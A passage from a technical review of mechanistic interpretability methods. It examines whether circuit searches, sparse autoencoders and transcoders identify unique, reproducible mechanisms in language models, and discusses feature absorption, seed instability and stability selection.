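The first is local linearity. Each edge $e$ adds a fixed vector $s_e$ to the outputs, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors plus a small error. Each vector has $D$ entries, the number of prompts times the number of outputs per prompt.

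The second is that there are many subsets. Suppose a circuit keeps $s$ of the $E$ edges, and no edge changes any entry by more than $B$. Each entry of the sum then lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Cut that range into bins of width $\delta$. If

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

there are more circuits than combinations of bins, so at least two circuits must agree to within $\delta$ on every entry.

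The third premise is a decision margin, meaning that the network's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. Changing each logit by less than $\gamma/2$ then can't change the top answer, so disagreements this small don't affect accuracy.

Linearity is a strong assumption when a search removes 96 percent of the edges. A more basic problem is that the counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and two sets of useless edges can also agree perfectly. To connect the circuits to the full network, the theorem separately assumes that every pruned circuit's logits stay within $\delta$ of the full network's, which is most of what one would want the theorem to prove.

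The counting condition is also hard to meet. GPT-2 small has about $10^{1937}$ subsets of 1,000 edges. If $\delta$ is as large as $B$, each entry has about 2,000 bins, and the inequality holds for up to 586 entries. But the two circuits it guarantees might differ by only a few edges. To guarantee a low overlap, Chen and colleagues need the average bin to hold more circuits than could overlap heavily with any given one. For an overlap of 4.1 percent, this stricter condition holds for at most four entries, such as the logit differences on four prompts. Low-overlap circuits can exist even when this condition fails, and the experiments found some, but the theorem doesn't explain why they exist on a whole dataset.

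### The influence of the target and the ablation

Each additional output that a circuit must match makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so requiring more matches should produce more similar circuits. Chen and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning by comparing a loss that covered only the right answer with the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Switching to the KL divergence raised the overlap between the two least similar circuits from 0.064 to 0.340 on IOI, and from 0.109 to 0.344 on a task about completing Python documentation.

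They also ran ACDC on IOI repeatedly, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer.

| Method and target | Removed edges carry | Mean edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, right answer | activity from an altered prompt | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, whole distribution | activity from an altered prompt | 499 | 226 | 787 |
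| ACDC, whole distribution | activity from an altered prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, whole distribution | zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

About half of an average ACDC circuit appears in every run when the search uses patching, compared with 14 percent when it uses zero ablation. For Edge Pruning, 45 percent of an average circuit appears in every run with the full target and 11 percent with the narrow one.

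Chen and colleagues regard the agreement under KL divergence as only apparent stability, because the search has to keep edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with choosing a name. That is reasonable if the behaviour to explain is the choice between two names. But more subgraphs can match a narrow target by accident, which is a good reason to require them to match more of the output.

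The most extreme results, the 4.1 percent overlap and the 11 edges in 20 runs, come from experiments that combine zero ablation, a narrow target and an explicit penalty on overlap. These choices probably cause much of the non-uniqueness. Nobody has varied the target and the ablation together within one method, so how much each contributes is unknown. Some non-uniqueness remains with patching and the full target, where the least similar pair shares only about a third of its edges.

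### Circuits that work on each other's inputs

Two circuits with low overlap may still compute the same thing in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues address this with transfer tests, in which they find a circuit using one kind of input and then run it on another.

In their copying task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and should predict "D". They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a control mixture. For each of these five word sets, they ran ACDC with patching three times in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

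The circuits look specialized when judged by their edges. Those for rare words are larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands. The difference in overlap is reliable, but at 0.013 to 0.032 it is tiny compared with how much repeated runs on one band differ. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385.

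The circuits showed very little specialization in the transfer tests. In the four larger models, they averaged 88 to 96 percent accuracy on their own band and 86 to 95 percent on the others. One exception was in the largest model, where circuits for frequent words reached only 72 percent on rare words, while circuits for rare words reached 92 percent on frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of what the smaller ones use. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry mostly reversed and transfer remained broad.

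They also looked for a core shared by the circuits. The strict core, made up of edges that appeared in all five conditions, recovered 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 percent in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions did much better, closing at least 99 percent of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters. Still, the strict core contains most of the heads known to perform this kind of copying, in which a head finds the earlier occurrence of a word and repeats what followed it.

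In another experiment, which doesn't depend on circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the full model's residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. So the later layers can decode the answer whichever band it came from.

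To check that the method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on prompts that start with one of two cues. The model must copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorized table after the other. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and the table on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule. Circuits were 99.9 percent accurate on their own rule and 58 percent accurate on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they differ this much. It is less certain to detect a subtler division in a pretrained model, particularly because ACDC makes one decision about each edge for all word positions and so can't separate two uses of the same edge at different positions.

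### Circuits that disagree

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method instead of the inputs and reached nearly the opposite result. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same description of a model for a regulator. He applied attribution methods such as EAP to IOI in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of published settings such as the objective, ablation, metric and prompts. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

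The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of its edges. The circuits also succeeded on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of examples, barely more than their accuracies alone would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

Differences in circuit size explain some of the low overlap. About a third of the circuits have 10 edges, and more than a quarter have 10,000. The overlap between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.1 percent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller, and such pairs make up 18 percent of all pairs.

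Many of the circuits also can't do the task. Average accuracy ranges from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.95, depending on circuit size. Over half of the circuits come from settings that score a circuit by comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing it. Removing a few edges can damage the network even if those edges can't do the task alone. It's unsurprising that such circuits differ, and their differences aren't evidence that there are many working mechanisms.

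The accurate circuits also have a kappa close to zero. At the sizes where accuracy averages 0.95, raw agreement is 0.92, but two circuits that are each right 95 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree about 91 percent of the time ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). Kappa then depends on the few examples that either circuit gets wrong.

The same calculation applies to Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits agree on 78 to 93 percent of examples in the four larger models. Given those circuits' accuracies, unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 79 to 92 percent, so their circuits may also have a kappa near zero. The agreement figure therefore can't show that the circuits share a mechanism. A kappa near zero wouldn't undermine their conclusion about word frequency, because circuits from different frequency bands agree at least as often as circuits from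 the same band.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Working circuits found by one method transfer well between kinds of input, but circuits from many methods don't behave alike when only some of the circuits work. Neither study shows that two accurate circuits make the same mistakes. Testing this would require harder inputs, on which circuits fail more often.

Mahale's results are more worrying for anyone who wants to know where a computation happens. The most common description places IOI mainly in early layers, and the next most common places it mainly in late ones. Even with circuit size held fixed, two analysts would name different parts of the network 27 percent of the time. They would disagree 38 percent of the time if the edges were random, so the circuits give only a little information about location.

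### A class, a core or a function

When the data don't identify a single subgraph, a researcher can report the whole class of subgraphs that pass. For the OR network, the correct answer is the list $\{C_1, C_2\}$, since either subgraph is enough. Penalizing overlap between subgraphs is a practical way to find more members of the class, but it only finds a sample of them. Under zero ablation, it may also find mechanisms that the full network never uses, and the three-edge chain is probably one of these.

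Circuits that share a core are easier to work with. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which suits circuits that branch around a common path. This method fails for the OR network, where the strict core is empty and a majority vote returns whichever of $C_1$ and $C_2$ the search found more often. The cutoff also matters, since changing it raised the core's performance from 14 percent of the circuits' accuracy to nearly all of it.

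The least demanding option is to ask only what the circuits compute, not where they are in the network. Transfer tests can show, for example, whether a model copies rare and common words by different methods. This is like using the lasso to predict $y$ correctly without knowing the support. It doesn't identify which heads to remove to stop the model copying.

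## Components that were themselves found with a sparsity penalty

Theorems about support recovery assume that the true variables are among the candidates. Attention heads and neurons are at least real parts of the network, but many circuits now consist of SAE features, as in CircuitLasso's study of acceptable sentences. Those features come from an earlier search with its own sparsity penalty. If that search merged two of the network's concepts or split one, selecting among its features cannot correct the error. Controlling false discoveries among the features cannot correct it either, because that method takes the features as given.

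In this section, a concept is a direction that the network itself uses, and a feature is an entry in the learned dictionary. Researchers hope that the features match the concepts.

### When a dictionary is identifiable

An SAE approximates each activation vector $x$ by

$$x \approx Dz + b,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, $b$ is a constant, and $z$, the code, is mostly zeros. The lasso gets its variables as data and estimates only their coefficients, while an SAE has to learn the variables too. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty on $z$. It also fixes every direction at length 1, because longer directions would otherwise allow smaller codes at no cost. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of each code.

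Even with a known dictionary, $x$ may have several sparse codes. If two codes with at most $m$ active features give the same $x$, their difference has at most $2m$ nonzero entries, and $D$ maps it to zero. So the code is unique if every set of $2m$ directions is linearly independent, a condition that *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) writes as spark$(D) > 2m$. Checking it takes a search through subsets. Donoho and Elad gave a cruder test in 2003, which needs only $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Codes are unique if

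$$m < \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right).$$

With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions (the length of GPT-2 small's vectors), $\mu$ is at least about 0.033, so this guarantee covers at most 15 active features.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use dictionaries of that size with 40 active features, and look for a weaker condition that only concerns combinations of features that actually occur. They prove that two SAEs trained on the same distribution will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct it almost without error and three other conditions hold. First, for any two inputs, all the features active on one or both must have nearly orthogonal directions. Second, the strengths of these features must vary enough. Third, the sets of active features must vary enough that, for every feature, some pairs of inputs share only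 that feature, and, for every two features, some pairs of inputs have one each and share none.

Correlated concepts can meet the last requirement, because correlation only makes some combinations rare, but nested concepts can't. Every labrador is a dog, so any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does prove that an SAE recovers the true concepts in the limit where almost no input has more than one active concept. That limit excludes nested concepts, because every input with "labrador" active also has "dog" active.

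### Dogs and labradors

Let the orthogonal unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions for "dog" and "labrador". Suppose 5 percent of inputs are labradors, with activation $f_1+f_2$, and 20 percent are other dogs, with activation $f_1$. The remaining inputs have zero activation.

| Dictionary | Squared error | ℓ1 penalty | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
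| $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0.271 | 0.25 |
| $f_1$ alone | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| $f_1+0.24f_2$ alone, rescaled to length 1 | 0.038 | 0.255 | 0.25 |

The true dictionary has a penalty of 1 on each dog that isn't a labrador and 2 on each labrador, so its average penalty is $0.2+0.05\times2=0.3$. The second dictionary represents a labrador with one feature of strength $\sqrt2$, which lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect. Its "dog" feature does not activate on labradors, which are a fifth of all dogs.

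Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. They let the second feature absorb a fraction $\delta$ of the dog direction and show that the penalty on a labrador is $2-\delta$, so full absorption gives the lowest penalty. Their proof doesn't fix the directions at length 1, but with that constraint the penalty is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ rises to 1.

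"A is for Absorption" reports an example in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE has a feature that is active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it is about five times as strong. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature, and the damage disappeared once the "starts with S" part of its direction was removed. This pattern, called absorption, appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

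If every dog belonged to a breed with its own feature, the "dog" feature would become unnecessary and disappear, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this effect from a condition that any optimum of the standard objective must meet. The condition implies that no feature is active only when another is active, unless the two point in the same direction. A dictionary without nested features is therefore no evidence that the network lacks nested concepts. A GPT-2 SAE passed this test on all of the roughly 14 million pairs of its 3,700 most active features, but failed it on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

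Now suppose that a later component $y$ reads only "dog". In terms of the absorbed features,

$$y = z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ is the strength of the "dog" feature and $z_2$ that of the labrador feature. A lasso that selects both has recovered the support perfectly, among the candidates it was given, and the circuit still has a false edge from "labrador" to $y$. If the dictionary had absorbed "dog" into 100 breeds, the circuit would need 101 features to describe a component that reads one concept.

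### Too narrow or too sparse

In the last two rows of the table, the SAE has room for only one feature. Keeping $f_1$ pure leaves an error of 0.05. Tilting it towards $f_2$ cuts the error by about a quarter and hardly changes the penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-feature SAE on concepts with these same frequencies and got a tilt of about a quarter, close to the 0.24 in the table.

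Hedging comes from the squared error, so it can occur whenever concepts are correlated, even if neither is nested in the other. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature tracking one picks up a negative amount of the other. The three researchers added 64 features to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones. The shift was largest in the narrowest SAEs, but it was larger than chance even with 65,536 features. Absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens and hedging gets worse as it narrows, so there may be no width that avoids both.

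One remedy for absorption is the matryoshka SAE, which trains the first few features to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group containing them, and so on. This protects general features like "dog". But the inner groups are narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues weighted the groups so that absorption and hedging partly cancel, which improved several benchmark scores, though no single set of weights works for every feature.

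The number of active features an SAE allows matters as much as its width. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 correlated concepts, 11 of them active on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active features learned the concepts exactly. One that allowed only 5 learned mixtures of concepts, because these gave a lower squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary did under the same limit (4.88). They also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Such an SAE is an inconsistent estimator, so more data won't make it converge to the true dictionary.

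Allowing too many active features also produces mixtures, but it leaves many features intact and is easier to correct than allowing too few. Lowering the limit on active features from 20 to 11 during training recovered the concepts, while raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully recover them.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, but in this toy model the correct dictionary would lose that comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between features, since mixing makes directions more alike. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true sparsity level. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once the number of active features fell below about 200. Single features and small groups of them also worked best as classifiers at roughly that number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features.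 The similarity curves can be flat over a wide range, so the measure is better for ruling out bad settings than for finding the right one.

### The same data with another seed

One test of a dictionary is to train it again from a different random start. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this test for an MLP block in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and the same data in the same order. A feature counted as shared if a single counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, both in the direction it reads and in the direction it writes. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared, and 30 percent were in Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear explanations, so a feature can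 be easy to label without being reproducible.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the directions that features write. By this looser standard, the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs.

| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% |
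|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Training a TopK SAE on ten billion tokens still left about 8 percent of its features unstable. Removing these unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tend to fill the same region of activation space in every run, but along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 concepts shared a plane. Every SAE found roughly the same plane, but each feature in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

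Agreement between seeds doesn't show that either dictionary is right about the network's concepts, though. The table's results are better for SAEs with few active features, which is where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found mixing. And since absorption lowers the penalty, perfectly trained SAEs would agree on the absorbed dictionary. Disagreement does show that at least one dictionary is wrong, if the network has a unique set of concepts.

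Runs with different seeds can also learn the same dictionary but produce different codes, which a circuit search uses as data. Nelson and colleagues prove this and propose three changes to prevent it: allowing features to have negative strengths, penalizing similar directions among features that are active together, and using an encoder that refines the code in several steps. On artificial data with randomly drawn directions, all three together raised the overlap between two runs' sets of active features from 11 to nearly 100 percent. On Pythia-160M, negative strengths alone raised it from 40 to 63 percent, but adding the penalty lowered it to 53, and then adding the encoder lowered it to 38. Nelson and colleagues attribute the drops to the optimization, since this last version had the lowest reconstruction error. Another possible explanation is that real activations don't meet the theorem's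 conditions.

Gerasimov and colleagues have a more direct remedy. They pool the features from several runs, remove duplicates, start a new SAE from those that reappear most often, and train it briefly. The resulting SAE explains almost as much variance as an ordinary one and has far fewer unstable features. This method can't remove an error that all the runs share.

### A replacement layer that computes something else

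A transcoder reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output through a sparse set of features, whereas an SAE only describes activations. This makes circuits easier to trace, because one transcoder's features affect the next one's linearly, except through attention. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders do at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, a transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly without computing it the way the layer does.

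*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example where the true method is known. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input, $y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned exactly these ReLU terms. When 5 percent of the training data were copies of one point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, and its ordinary features changed so that they stay off at $p$.

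The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, but the sparsity penalty favors a solution that does. The faithful method needs three active features at $p$, each of strength 1, while the memorized one needs only one. Even under a plain ℓ1 penalty with directions of length 1, replacing the three features with one would reduce the penalty from 3 to $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Olah found that memorized features form only when the data repeat a point and the training rewards sparsity. Dorrell's analysis similarly shows that, for SAEs with enough features, giving every data point its own feature is an optimal solution.

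At $p$ the two computations have the same output, but they respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose the extra feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and the third input drops from 1 to 0.9. The original layer outputs $(1,1,0.9)$. The extra feature alone outputs $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$, because it makes each output depend on all three inputs. A circuit traced at $p$ would include those false dependencies.

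Olah's proposed fix, Jacobian matching, penalizes differences in these responses as well as in the outputs. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes with each input. Comparing the responses to random small changes keeps the computation manageable. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder could still score well without recovering the true mechanism by using features that are barely active but have very large weights. A perfect match would also be undesirable in a real model, because a neuron that serves several concepts adds small responses unrelated to the one in use. Olah asks readers to hold all of this with low confidence.

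An ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the network's mechanism, because it has to match the network's activity after every layer using one step of its own. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because each feature can write to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a Boolean toy model that they can rewrite a circuit with several steps as a sum of one-step circuits that together behave the same.

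The labrador example suggests why this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose layer 1 computes $B$, and layer 2 computes $C$, which is true when both $B$ and some input $A$ are true. A faithful description uses two active features whenever $C$ is true, one in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one layer-1 feature for "$B$ with $A$", which writes both $B$ and $C$, and another for "$B$ without $A$". Only one feature is then active at a time, and the edge from $B$ to $C$ is missing before any search for a circuit begins.

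## Sampling error and false discoveries

Circuit searches work from a sample of prompts, usually averaging each edge's effect over the sample and keeping the edges with the largest averages. The circuit they return is therefore an estimate, and another sample can give a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the estimate varies and where the variation comes from.

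### Small errors near a cutoff

They first measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching it separately on each prompt for IOI and Greater-Than (the task of completing year ranges). Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When EAP estimated the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

These figures describe single prompts. Averaging over $n$ prompts divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so with 100 prompts, an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of 10 percent of that mean. But a search makes a yes-or-no decision about every edge, which can amplify small errors. Suppose the edge's true mean is 1 and the cutoff is 0.95. About 69 percent of 100-prompt samples will include the edge, so two samples will disagree about it 43 percent of the time. With 400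 prompts per sample, they will still disagree 27 percent of the time. More prompts reduce the number of borderline edges, but in a graph with thousands of edges, a few will nearly always lie close to the cutoff.

### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects whole circuits by running EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The overlap between circuits (shared edges as a fraction of the edges in either) averaged 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the table covers only the five cases that have all three figures.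 Its last two columns give the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree.

| | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
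| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives a change of wording better than it survives sampling noise. These numbers are weak evidence for this, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The gap between the first two columns probably reflects a difference in size or content between the original and generated datasets. The error rates also suggest such a difference. On IOI, Llama's circuits disagree with the model on about two thirds of the original prompts, but on only 15 to 22 percent of the generated ones. The low bootstrap overlap there comes from circuits that mostly don't work. The Greater-Than figures are more worrying, because those circuits work about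 equally well on both kinds of data and still overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42 across bootstrap samples.

Changing the search settings can matter even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues ran the search with seven combinations of estimator, averaging rule and ablation, and compared the resulting circuits with a reference circuit. On IOI the overlap fell as low as 0.071, with circuits of 9 and 6 edges sharing one edge. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and all seven disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. On Greater-Than, a 10-edge circuit that agreed with the model on 80 percent of prompts shared three edges with the 28-edge reference. Their overlap was 0.086, while the maximum possible for circuits of those sizes was 0.36.

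The variation is limited in GPT-2 small, where 330 Greater-Than circuits found under many different settings together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. The most common edge appeared in 92 percent of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. They also point out that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since better estimators or more data might remove some of the instability.

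### Better scores and mixed templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores an edge. If $a^k$ is the edge's activity at step $k$ of the $K$ steps from the altered prompt to the clean one, and $g_k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it, EAP-IG's score is

$$(a^K-a^0)\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k .$$

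Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), instead multiplies each gradient by the change in activity during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

The difference matters when the activity moves unevenly. In an example from Wu and colleagues' proof, one edge's activity rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 2/3, which is also the CEAP score, but EAP-IG gives $\tfrac53\times\tfrac23=\tfrac{10}{9}$. A second edge rises by 1 at every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its effect and both scores are 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges by their patching effects when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The proof doesn't cover redundant components, whose effects aren't additive.

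A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four models and three tasks, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000 and keeping each template separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

Searches usually mix templates, which adds variance. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on every prompt from one template and 0 on every prompt from another. If the templates are equally common, the effect has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, even though it never varies within a template. When Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small separately on each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups.

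They also ran each prompt's circuit on the other prompt. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second pair contrasted "The teachers the parent" with "The teachers the parents". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.126. They shared about 164 edges, compared with about 17 expected from random choice. On the second prompt, the full model favored the right verb form by 0.120 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favored it by 0.072, but the first prompt's circuit favored the wrong form by 0.224. The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, favoring the right form by 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

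Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. Low overlap alone doesn't support this, since the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words overlapped little but still worked on each other's inputs. The failed transfer is better evidence, but it comes from a single chosen pair. Differences between templates also can't explain all the variation, since Greater-Than uses essentially one sentence frame and the exact effects of its edges still vary by about half their mean.

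Training with sparse weights doesn't seem to merge the templates' circuits. In two of Gao and colleagues' models with similar loss, the average overlap between templates' circuits on a quotation-closing task was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On a task about Python's "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both.

Some of the variation is harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become very large on a prompt where the model has almost no preference. On one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Wu and colleagues recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that a few such prompts don't dominate the score.

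### Keeping what recurs

Statisticians have a standard response to unstable selection. In stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010, one draws a random half of the data, runs the search on it, and repeats this many times. One then keeps the variables that the search selects in at least a share $\pi$ of the halves, with $\pi$ above 1/2. If the search selects $q$ of the $p$ variables on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

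$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, with $q=500$ and $\pi=0.9$, this is 9.6 false edges.

The proof pairs each half with the remaining half of the data. A variable selected in a share $\pi$ of the halves must be selected in both members of at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the pairs. Because the two halves are independent, an irrelevant variable with at most a $q/p$ chance of being selected in one has at most a $(q/p)^2$ chance of being selected in both. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this happens in at least a share $2\pi-1$ of the pairs is at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant variables gives the bound.

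The cap of $q/p$ assumes that the search does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that the search doesn't favor some over others. Edges in a network are unlikely to be exchangeable, because a search is more likely to pick an irrelevant edge if it comes from a very active component or one whose activity tracks the true inputs.

The variable $x_3$ from the three-variable example shows how far off the bound can be. With 997 independent irrelevant variables and noise of variance 1 added, the lasso with $\lambda=0.1$, run on halves of 10,000 observations, will select $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in nearly every half and almost never anything else. For $q=3$ and $\pi=0.9$, the bound on the expected number of false selections is 0.011, but the actual number is about 1, because $x_3$ is a false selection. With more data, the lasso selects $x_3$ even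 more reliably.

A search can also be stable when several mechanisms fit equally well. In the OR network, a search that always breaks the tie in favor of $C_1$ returns $C_1$ from every sample.

### Two versions for circuits

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) and *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) both adapt the idea of keeping what recurs, but they vary different things.

| | Stability selection | CIRCUS | Certified Circuits |
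|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | which half of the data the search uses | the thresholds for pruning one prompt's graph | which examples survive random deletion |
| What stays in | variables above a chosen share | edges in every version | components above a chosen share |
| Guarantee | a bound on expected false selections, given exchangeability | none | the majority vote survives a set number of edits to the dataset |

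CIRCUS starts from a graph of transcoder features for a single prompt and prunes it with several combinations of a node threshold and an edge threshold. If the combinations run from lenient to strict, the edges they share are those of the strictest one, so Parekh uses combinations that are strict about nodes and lenient about edges, or the reverse. Parekh acknowledges that the resulting scores don't control false discoveries, because a fixed list of thresholds doesn't meet the exchangeability assumption.

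On 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the edges common to nine versions carried 81 percent of the graph's total edge weight. They carried more weight than an equal number of random edges from the combined versions on 37 of the 50 prompts, but on only 20 when five versions were used. Patching the model gave clearer results. Patching the nodes shared by all versions moved the output 57 percent as far as patching every node found in any version, compared with 20 percent for the same number of random nodes.

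The method does find nodes that matter, but surviving every threshold mostly shows that an edge is strong. In a run with 25 versions, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one. Because every version comes from the same graph, a strong but false edge that the transcoder introduced will survive them all.

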